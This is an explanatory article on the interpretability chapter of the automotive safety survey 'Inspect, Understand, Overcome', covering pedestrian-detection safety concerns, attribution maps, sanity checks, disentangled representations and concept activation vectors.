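# Interpretability methods in the safety survey "Inspect, Understand, Overcome" by Sebastian Houben and co-authors

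## The survey and the safety problem it addresses, 2019 to 2022

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), by Sebastian Houben, Stephanie Abrecht and colleagues, surveys methods for making deep neural networks safer, mainly for automated driving. A deep neural network (DNN) is a model made of many layers of numerical operations, whose settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer. A perception DNN uses data from a car's cameras or lidar (a laser scanner) to detect objects or label pixels. Forty-one authors from carmakers, suppliers, universities and research institutes, nearly all in Germany, put the survey online in April 2021. A revised version opens the book *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben. The survey's fifth chapter, about six pages long in the book, reviews interpretability methods, which aim to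 make a network's computations understandable to people.

### KI Absicherung and its pedestrian detector

The survey came out of KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a research project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. The project's budget was €41 million, of which the German economics ministry paid €19.2 million, according to *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), a press release from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS in the project's last days. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, among them Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental and Valeo. Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the science, and Houben headed the institute's part of the project from early 2020.

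The partners tried to develop a safety argument for one function, pedestrian detection. A safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case, sets out, from claims down to evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Fabian Hüger of Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD described the set-up in a 2021 talk, *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*. Opel supplied a network that draws two-dimensional boxes around people, and BMW supplied one that draws three-dimensional boxes. Intel's network did semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. Two more variants separated individual people from one another and estimated their body poses. Much of the imagery was synthetic, which, according to Fraunhofer IKS, another partner, let the project cover many situations in which a pedestrian can appear, including ones outside the usual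 operating conditions.

A pedestrian detector is a good test case because it is safety-critical and nobody can fully specify what it should do. For an ordinary car function, engineers state a requirement, break it into smaller requirements for the parts, and check each part against its own. The requirement "detect every person on the road ahead" is easy to state, but the detector receives pixel values, and no list of pixel patterns covers people in wheelchairs, people under umbrellas, and people half hidden behind a van. The lack of a full specification makes the detector hard to check, but it is also the reason to use deep learning. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and two colleagues (2020), who all worked at Bosch, write that deep learning is attractive for driving because it copes with problems that no one can fully specify.

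Hüger argues that carmakers can't make a plausible case for safety through test driving alone, especially when updates keep changing the software.

### What can go wrong while everything works

Take one detector as an example. Its input x is a camera image and its output y is a set of boxes, each with a confidence score. The developers collect N images, people draw the correct boxes on them, and training then adjusts the network so as to make the quantity

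−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the N examples and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct boxes yᵢ given the image xᵢ. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to what the human labellers drew. Nothing in it refers to heads, legs or walking. Whatever pixel patterns happen to go along with the boxes will do, and Willers and colleagues stress that current networks pick up correlations of this kind, not semantic or causal relationships.

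The detector could miss a child in a dark raincoat at dusk even if every chip works and the code has no bug. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, doesn't address this case because it deals with hazards from malfunctions. A second standard, ISO/PAS 21448 of 2019, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as intended but whose design isn't good enough for some situation.

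Willers and colleagues fit neural networks into that second standard with a causal chain. It starts with a *safety concern*, an underlying issue that may harm the safety of the system. In the example, the training images may have included too few children in dark clothes. The concern leads to a functional insufficiency, here a general weakness on dark clothing in poor light. The weakness stays hidden until a triggering event, here the child's appearance that evening, leads to an error, and the network draws no box around the child. The error does not necessarily lead to injury, because another part of the car, such as a radar, may still register the child, or the detector may find her in the next frame, a fraction of a second later.

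Under SOTIF, developers should understand the system, its limits and the conditions that expose those limits. People describe these conditions in terms of weather, lighting and objects. But the network operates on pixel values, and a condition that strongly affects its behavior may not correspond to anything a person would think to name.

### "Incomprehensible behaviour" as a safety concern

Willers and colleagues list nine safety concerns. Several are about data, such as poor labels or a world that changes after training. Others are about the network itself, which may report high confidence when it is wrong, or may be brittle, meaning that a slight change in the image can upset the output. The third concern, "incomprehensible behavior", differs from most of the others because it needn't cause any error. A detector could be excellent and still incomprehensible, but its developers would have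 a hard time showing that it was excellent.

Fault tree analysis is hard to apply to a neural network because it requires knowing what could cause each failure. The engineer puts an unwanted event, such as "car fails to brake for pedestrian", at the top of a diagram and lists what could bring it about, such as failed brakes or a missing brake command. Each of these gets its own causes underneath, joined by "and" or "or", until the tree ends in basic faults that someone can prevent or assign a failure rate. Engineers can state the causes of a brake failure. To do the same for "the detector missed the pedestrian", they would need to say which features of the image lead to a miss and how, but the features a network learns, and how they affect its output, are mostly unintelligible to people. Willers and colleagues conclude that finding the causes of a network's failures is difficult and sometimes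 infeasible. Common cause analysis, which looks for a single cause that could defeat several supposedly independent safeguards at once, has the same problem.

Developers can legitimately treat the network as a sealed box, measure how often it fails, and put that number at the end of the branch, but the number is weaker evidence than it seems. A failure rate from a test set holds on the road only if the test images and the road images are independent samples from the same distribution. The situations that matter most are also rare, and catching them all by chance would take a practically impossible amount of driving. Standard metrics also count every miss equally. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away. This error hardly affects safety, but it counts as much in the average as overlooking someone directly in front of the car.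 With a causal account of errors, developers would know where to look for the rare failures and which of them to worry about. Lacking one is a loss even when the statistics are good, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) kept the concern in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* when they expanded the list from nine entries to fourteen.

Willers and colleagues call interpretability methods "gray-box" because they think that turning the network into a fully transparent white box will be "scarcely possible in the foreseeable future". The term covers methods that mark the decisive parts of an input image and methods that force the network to give more readable outputs, such as an object's attributes as well as its class. Willers and colleagues say that neither kind makes an analytical safety evaluation possible, but the methods can still contribute to a safety case.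 They can make a test result more informative. For example, if the detector misses the child in the raincoat, a map of the decisive pixels may suggest what it responded to instead. The methods may also help to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, for instance by checking whether the decisive pixels lie where they usually do for that class of object.

"Inspect, Understand, Overcome" adds, in one sentence, that developers must show that the gray-box methods are themselves trustworthy, which is "a non-trivial task as well". This matters because gray-box methods are the only remedy for incomprehensible behaviour in the paper's table of concerns and remedies, so the table lists no alternative if an explanation method misleads its users. Brittleness has five remedies. Three other concerns also have just one each, but two of those remedies are guidelines, for labelling and for keeping test data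 separate from training data, which a team can adopt and a reviewer can check.

### The survey and who wrote what

The survey adopts this vocabulary. Its introduction defines a *safety mechanism* as any method that addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible manner. Nine chapters then cover mechanisms ranging from the choice of training data to the compression of finished networks, and one of these chapters is on interpretability.

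The April 2021 version lists the writers of each part. Houben wrote the introduction with Michael Mock, Timo Sämann, Gesina Schwalbe and Joachim Sicking, and the preface to the 2022 book credits him with preparing the survey's first draft in collaboration with the project partners. He is not listed as a writer of the interpretability chapter, so its judgements on particular methods are other people's. The book version omits the names for each part, so someone quoting it could easily credit the whole survey to its first author.

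Felix Brockherde, then at the engineering firm umlaut, opens the chapter and lays out its plan. He distinguishes three strategies for making a network more transparent:

- Developers can open the network and study its intermediate representations, the numbers that its inner layers compute for an input. In the pedestrian detector, one would look for an inner quantity that rises and falls with the presence of, say, a leg. Felix Hauser, Jan Kronenberger and Seyed Eghbal Ghobadi wrote this part.
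- They can leave the inside alone and ask which pixels mattered for a given prediction. Stephanie Abrecht, Brockherde and Toshika Srivastava wrote the part on pixel attribution. Abrecht was also one of the four authors of the Bosch paper, and the opening of this part closely follows that paper's account of incomprehensible behaviour.
- They can build an interpretable proxy, a simpler model such as a set of if-then rules that imitates the detector and that people can read in its place. This part is by Schwalbe, then at Continental.

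In Brockherde's plan, visual analytics is the fourth strand and underlies the others. He attributes the demand for such methods to doctors, who wanted reasons before they would trust a model, and to financial regulation, which required firms to be able to justify their decisions. He says it also came from researchers' worries about "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

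A month before the survey appeared, Houben and Mock (2021) gave two uses for interpretability in the Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, a short article for a general audience. Interpretability lets developers trace an error back to the model and make a targeted improvement, and it exposes shortcut learning, where a prediction rests on a chance correlation in the training data rather than a causal relationship. For example, a detector that had learned to find pedestrians by the stripes of zebra crossings might score well on a test set full of crossings and miss people everywhere else.

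The second use, exposing the zebra-crossing shortcut, requires less of a method than the first. An explanation only has to raise a suspicion, which developers can then test by showing the detector people away from crossings. To trace an error back to its source, the explanation has to be right about the network, which comes close to the causal account that Willers and colleagues thought hardly possible. Houben and Mock offer no experiment for either use, as one would expect in an article of that kind. The book version of the survey adds a weaker form of the tracing idea to its introduction, where interpretability "might allow" developers to trace failures back.

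### Visual analytics

Visual analytics combines automatic computation with interactive graphics, so that an analyst can steer the computation in response to what the graphics show. Elena Schulz of Fraunhofer IAIS, who wrote this part of the survey, observes that images and video are poorly suited to fully automatic analysis because their information isn't in the form of numbers with a plain meaning. As a guideline, she offers a rule by the computer scientist Daniel Keim: run an analysis first, show the important results, let the user zoom in, filter and analyse further, and supply details on demand.

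To find a weakness in the pedestrian detector, an analyst might start by having a program run it on 50,000 test images. The program plots each image as a dot on a two-dimensional map, with images that produce similar numbers inside the network close together. The analyst colours the misses red, notices a red clump and opens some of its images. Most show people beside parked vans, so she filters the test set for vans, and the computer calculates the miss rate for that group. The map lets her find a group that the program could not have named, in a test set too large for her to look through.

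Schulz writes that where a complex model needs a stringent safety argument, visual analytics allows people to build the argument on steps that humans can understand. This is plausible as a description of how engineers find weaknesses, but as a claim about safety arguments it goes further than her evidence. She describes no argument that anyone had built this way, and she herself calls visual analytics a relatively new approach to neural networks. She also leaves open how best to compare two models and decide which does better in a given situation, which a carmaker would want to know before every software update. The map of dots also depends on the computation behind it. A clump that an analyst finds easy to understand may reflect the way the program flattened thousands of numbers into two, in which case a safety argument based on it would be wrong even if everyone could follow it.

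### Many mechanisms and practical experience

"Inspect, Understand, Overcome" notes in its introduction that most mechanisms target one particular insufficiency, so a safety argument for a whole system will in many cases need a variety of them. The project worked on that assumption. Hüger describes about 80 mechanisms under development and evaluation, and small teams in which the developer of a method works with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to turn the method into evidence. His slides illustrate the procedure with brittleness. The requirement is that the detector keep working under reasonable disturbances, the metric is performance on corrupted images, and the change in that metric after a method is applied serves as evidence. His list also includes two mechanisms related to interpretability, a check on attention heatmaps and a way of enforcing human concepts during training, but the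 slides give no metric for either. A metric is harder to define for these because explanations, unlike corrupted images, usually have no correct answers to compare with.

Houben and colleagues conclude that the reviewed methods alone "will not provide safe ML systems", and that future extensions of them won't either, because complex real-world settings can be quantified only up to a point. They want developers to gain practical experience as well as better methods, by using the mechanisms on real systems, gathering evidence, building a tight safety argument from it, and testing whether that argument holds in varied situations. They argue that every robot or vehicle that acts on what a deep network perceives needs this kind of reasoning before it is widely used.

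## Methods that mark the pixels behind a prediction, up to 2021

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, marks the pixels of an input image that mattered for one prediction. Houben and colleagues sort the methods that produce these maps into three kinds: gradient-based, activation-based and perturbation-based. All three are easiest to understand for a classifier, a network that gives a whole image one label. Suppose x is a cropped camera image and F(x) is the classifier's score for the label "person".

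### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of F with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is already used in training, computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers. A developer can use a single backward pass to get a value for every pixel and display the large values as bright spots.

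Such a map can fail on exactly the predictions the network is sure of. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has only one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When x changes from a baseline of 0, which stands for the absence of the feature, to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only x can have caused this rise. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and the gradient method assigns x no importance.

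Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. The distance from baseline to input is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a developer replaces the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

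The developer also has to choose the baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, on which the network's score should be close to zero. Because the first factor in the formula is the difference between the pixel and the baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the network does with it, and very dark pixels get little. If a detector recognised a child in a road scene by the outline of a dark raincoat, the map would attribute the detection mostly to the brighter pixels around the coat.

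Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, also works backwards from the output, but it passes down shares of the score. In its basic form, LRP divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received 2 units from one neuron and 1 from another, LRP assigns 4 to the first and 2 to the second. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.

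Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because its result depends on how the layers carry out the computation. Training can produce either network, depending on the starting values. Someone who wants to know which inputs drive the output would regard the difference between the maps as an artefact.

### Maps from the last layers

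Activation-based methods start from a feature map near the end of the network. In an image network, each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image some learned feature is present. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues in 2016, weights these grids by their influence on the class score y:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, i and j index its cells, and Z is the number of cells. The weight wₖ is therefore the average gradient of the score over the grid. The final ReLU keeps only the regions that contribute positively to the class score, and the program enlarges the result to the size of the image. Since Grad-CAM also needs gradients, the survey's first two categories are not clearly separate.

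The maps are also blurry. With a grid of 14 by 14 cells on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a distant pedestrian may fit into one or two cells. Grad-CAM can show that the network responded to something near the person, but it can't separate the legs from the kerb. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by multiplying it with the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass.

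### Changing the image and watching the output

Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. It repeats this at every position, and the recorded drops form the map.

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi (2017) use optimisation to find the region to remove. The procedure searches for a small area whose deletion, for example by blurring, lowers the score. This avoids fixing the size and shape of the patch in advance, but the search can also pick out a few odd pixels that change the output only because of quirks in the network. To prevent this, such methods usually delete larger, smoother regions.

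Houben and colleagues write that perturbation methods are much easier to interpret, while gradient methods are often faster. The first judgement makes sense because "the score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 when we covered the legs" describes something that happened, while a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes that nobody made. But an occlusion map with 1,000 positions takes 1,000 runs of the network for one image. According to the survey, perturbation methods haven't spread because of their computing time and their restriction to one image at a time.

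The other methods' restriction to single images also matters, because a safety argument needs claims about the system. Felix Brockherde writes in the chapter's opening that "aggregated explanations" of decisions can make the system itself interpretable, but the part on attribution describes no way to aggregate maps.

### Evidence that the maps help to find failures

The survey states that developers currently use these techniques mostly to diagnose the causes of wrong behaviour. Its source is *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), an interview study by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues. Interviews can establish what people use the maps for, but not how often a map leads them to the right cause.

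The best-known success is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing what Machines Really Learn* (2019) by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, which the chapter cites for the worry about "Clever Hans" predictors. Heatmaps showed that an image classifier recognised horses by a source tag, a piece of text in the photograph unrelated to the animal. Accuracy alone would not have exposed this, because a test set drawn from the same collection contains the same tags. A developer can check the suspicion by covering the tag. The case suited the method unusually well because the wrong cue was compact, separate from the horse and easy for anyone to recognise as wrong. If a pedestrian detector relied too much on the contrast between trousers and asphalt, its heatmap would mark the pedestrian's legs, where a reviewer expects it to, so the reviewer might not notice the problem.

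Chapter 5 reports no case in which someone used an attribution map to find a failure in a driving network. Its evidence for using the maps to diagnose networks comes from other fields and from practitioners' accounts of what they do.

### Judging a map without a correct answer

According to the survey, there is no agreed definition of a good attribution map, and people disagree even about what counts as a good explanation. Researchers therefore have no set of correct maps (a ground truth) to compare with, so they evaluate methods indirectly. The survey describes two ways of doing this, which are checking a method against axioms and removing the pixels it ranks highest.

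Integrated gradients is the standard example of the axiomatic approach. One axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the one-input network shows. Another axiom requires that networks computing the same function get identical attributions, and LRP violates it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

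The axioms rule out some methods but don't determine which attribution is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 when its inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole rise, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, and credits each with ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a certain class.

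The removal test deletes pixels in order of their rank and favors the method that makes the network's performance drop fastest. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that performance may also drop because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. They reject a further test, which measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that people drew around the object, because the surroundings can legitimately contribute to a prediction. This second test could be harmful in safety work. For the detector that finds pedestrians by the stripes of zebra crossings, a map that exposed this flaw would score badly because it would lie mostly outside the box. A map that highlighted the person would score well even though it hid the flaw.

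The same example shows why an odd map is hard to act on. If the bright spots are on the stripes, the network may have learned a bad shortcut, or the attribution method may have produced an artefact. The survey mentions this ambiguity only for gradient-based methods. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the network from errors in the method or from side effects of altering the image. To resolve the ambiguity, a developer would need to run a separate experiment that does not rely on the map.

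A map of pixels cannot show negative evidence. For example, a network may label a figure "pedestrian" partly because there is no bicycle under it, but an absent bicycle has no pixels to mark. The survey calls this an open research question.

### Sanity checks and the reply to them

Nobody can say what the correct map is, but a map meant to explain a trained network should at least change when the training is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) built two tests on this idea.

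The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until none of the learned weights remain, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned about digits or animals should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

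Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues show that these maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in an image without a network or training data. A crisp outline of a pedestrian may therefore convince an engineer that the network has detected the person when the outline only reflects edges in the photograph.

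Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by attribution size stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, were scrambled almost at once. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the method passes if one keeps the signs.

Houben and colleagues cite the sanity checks as evidence that much research is still needed, but they don't say which methods failed. They include the paper that introduced Guided Backpropagation in their list of gradient-based approaches without warning readers that the method was one of those that failed.

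Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) published a stronger reply after the survey, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that the checks and a removal test rank the methods in nearly opposite order. For the removal test, they blurred the 30 patches that each method ranked highest, on 1,000 images and several networks. The patches ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP mattered more to the network than those ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients. Binder and some of the co-authors had developed LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but others can check their two explanations.

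One concerns the measure of similarity. A common choice, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. The check rewards low similarity, which means that a method that ignores the network and outputs random dots gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, and this helps them.

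The other explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

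They accept the checks as a pass-or-fail test of whether randomisation has any effect, but reject them as a way to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and most of the original finding still stands. The argument about intact lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, and even then the maps of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, reran the tests and found that all the methods they tried that leave the gradients unmodified during backpropagation respond to randomised weights. But noise passes too, so a pass is weak evidence, and a safety argument can use the checks only to rule a method out.

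### An early method for street scenes

The survey also cautions that researchers had shown most methods only on classification, so it was unclear how they would transfer to object detection and semantic segmentation. But Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, all at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, had already adapted the perturbation approach to segmentation in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), which the survey cites.

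A segmentation network makes thousands of predictions per image, so the user first has to say which ones need explaining. In grid saliency the user selects a region R, for instance the pixels of one cyclist. The method leaves the cyclist in place, blanks out the surroundings, and looks for the smallest part M of the surroundings that must come back for the network to be as confident as before. It minimises

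λ‖M‖₁ + (1/|R|) Σ_R max(f_c(x) − f_c(x_M), 0)

where f_c is the network's score for class c at a pixel and x_M is the image with only M restored. The first term charges for the size of M, at a price set by λ. The second is the average loss of confidence inside R. If the network needs no context, M comes out empty.

Hoyer and colleagues also partly made up for the missing ground truth by building a known bias into the data. They put handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and, in one version of the data, made a certain texture appear if and only if a certain digit did. They could confirm that a network had learned the bias by testing it on unbiased images, where its performance on that digit should drop. A good map should then highlight the texture. Grid saliency located it precisely, while versions of plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps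 of several noisy copies of an image) gave noisy maps that did not reflect the bias. However, Hoyer and colleagues developed both grid saliency and the benchmark, and the added texture is a much cleaner cue than anything in a street scene.

Hoyer and colleagues also applied the method to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from cities in Germany and elsewhere. In one image, the network correctly labelled a cyclist's legs as "rider" but wrongly labelled the upper body as "person". The bicycle was salient for the legs but not for the upper body, which suggests that the network failed to connect the upper body with the bicycle. Of the work that chapter 5 cites, this example comes closest to diagnosing a driving failure, although the labels had already revealed the error and the map only suggested a reason for it. In a photograph from a general collection, the network labelled a cow as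 a horse, and the method attributed the error to the road. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the background, the network labelled the cow correctly, which supported that explanation.

### Deletion as an observer

In the survey's eighth chapter, Jonas Löhdefink and Julia Rosenzweig discuss black-box models, which one can query but not open. A carmaker may have only this kind of access to a finished detector it buys from a supplier. They describe *observers*, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs to check whether it behaves as expected. A model-explaining observer changes the input to find what causes a change in the output. Their main example is Fong and Vedaldi's deletion method. If a tiny change to the image produces a drastically different output, that is a sign that something is misleading the network.

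An anomaly-detecting observer checks whether inputs, outputs or pairs of the two look unusual. Löhdefink and Rosenzweig see high potential for using these detectors during operation because they don't need to modify the model's input. A car that must decide in a fraction of a second whether to brake has no time to process hundreds of altered copies of each frame. They base their argument on how the two kinds of observer work and report no comparison on a driving system.

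The anomaly detector is faster partly because its task is easier. One example compares the distribution of images on the road with that of the training images and warns the system when they differ too much. Estimating a distribution takes many images, so this kind of detector is better suited to detecting fog or an unfamiliar city than a single child in a dark raincoat. Its warning also doesn't show which part of the scene the network got wrong.

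## Internal representations, concepts and simpler stand-in models, up to 2021

Attribution maps link a network's output to its input pixels but don't show what the layers in between compute. The numbers in those layers represent what the pedestrian detector has extracted from the image before it reaches a result. They are hard to interpret because a single number often mixes several things. For example, it may rise with a person's height, the brightness of the street and the presence of a bicycle.

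### Disentangled representations and the β-VAE

A disentangled representation has separate components for separate factors in the data, such as one number for an object's position and another for its size. Houben and colleagues write that such representations are easier for people to interpret. They describe the factors as statistically independent, but Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) point out in *β-VAE* that older statistical methods produce independent components that generally don't match the factors behind the images.

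Their own method builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together without labels. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, with some uncertainty around each, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image well. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for the image, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution whose components are independent and each follow a bell curve. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β penalises this departure more heavily.

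Raising β has two effects, which *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) separates. Averaged over all images, the KL term equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where I(x; z) is the amount of information that z carries about the image and q(z) is the distribution of z over the whole data set. Penalising the second part pushes the components towards independence. Penalising the first part removes information, so the rebuilt images become blurry. Higgins and colleagues add that the representation may lose some factors altogether, particularly those that change only a few pixels. A distant child in a street scene is a factor of this kind.

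If β is too high, z has too little capacity for the number of factors, and the encoder has to mix them again. In *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) also find through analysis and simulation that performance peaks at a finite β.

To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in shape, size, rotation and position. They drew pairs of images that shared one factor and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the differences between the images' representations, z. Its accuracy was 99.23% with a β-VAE (β = 4) and 61.58% with an ordinary VAE. Independent component analysis, which the survey lists among the established ways to obtain disentangled representations, reached 42%, no better than raw pixels.

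### The dispute over disentangling

The survey reports conflicting findings on whether disentangling works and whether it helps. Its negative evidence includes *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), which proves that no method can disentangle from unlabelled images alone unless it makes assumptions that happen to fit the data.

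For example, suppose two independent factors, a and b, follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A model that generates images from a and b can be rewritten to use these two new factors instead, and it will produce the same images equally often. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density, and there are always infinitely many equivalent models.

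Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have enough structure for suitable assumptions to work, so they ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Settings that scored best on one data set and metric did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials on a different data set and metric.

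They then tested whether disentangled representations reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task, reading the true factors off the representation. For each model they divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The survey reports this as showing that "even small latent spaces" do not reduce the need for data, but every model in the study had a representation of the same size, ten components.

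*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) supports the other side, and shares two authors with the first study. The team used puzzles modelled on a human intelligence test, in which eight pictures fill all but the last cell of a three-by-three grid. The solver picks the missing picture from six candidates by working out which properties stay constant along each row. The team trained 360 encoders, and then ten reasoning networks on each encoder's output, 3,600 in all. Early in training, the networks with more disentangled inputs solved clearly more puzzles. By the end, this link had largely disappeared, and how well the encoder preserved the image mattered more.

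"Early" here means up to 20,000 training steps. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the advantage held for up to 640,000 puzzles, which is a small sample only by the standards of artificial data. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with encoders trained with limited supervision, and again found a benefit only with few samples.

The survey calls the two results a "direct contrast". Van Steenkiste and colleagues call theirs complementary, because the earlier study used a much simpler task, and this is the better description. The longer version of the earlier study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also concludes more cautiously that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the need for data.

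Neither experiment tested whether a person could understand the components. The scores also require the true factors behind each image, which are known for computer-drawn hearts and squares but not for street photographs. Houben and colleagues conclude that disentangling alone might not make a network's output interpretable, and that the components must also correspond to concepts people understand. For example, a component might isolate a pattern of contrast that has no name.

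### Concept activation vectors

With a concept activation vector (CAV), an analyst names a concept and then looks for it in a trained network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for classifiers. An analyst could use it, for example, to test whether a network's score for "person" depends on heads.

She collects 50 image crops that show heads and 50 random crops that don't. She runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer, say 512 numbers per crop, so each crop becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side with the heads.

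Next she takes 100 pedestrian images and calculates for each image x

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "person". S(x) is positive if a small step from f(x) in the direction of "head" would raise the score. The result for the whole class, the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), is the share of images with a positive S(x). If 83 of the 100 are positive, it is 0.83.

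A single score of 0.83 proves little, because the classifier will find some boundary between any two groups of images. If the analyst replaces the heads with random crops, the resulting direction means nothing but may still score 0.9. The gradients of the 100 images may all point roughly the same way, so that a random direction aligns with nearly all of them or almost none. Another random direction may therefore score 0.1, and the average over many should be close to 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random counterexamples each time, and test statistically whether the scores differ from 0.5. The analyst can keep the concept "head" if its scores stay near 0.83, but should drop it if they scatter widely around 0.5. In one network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" but failed this test.

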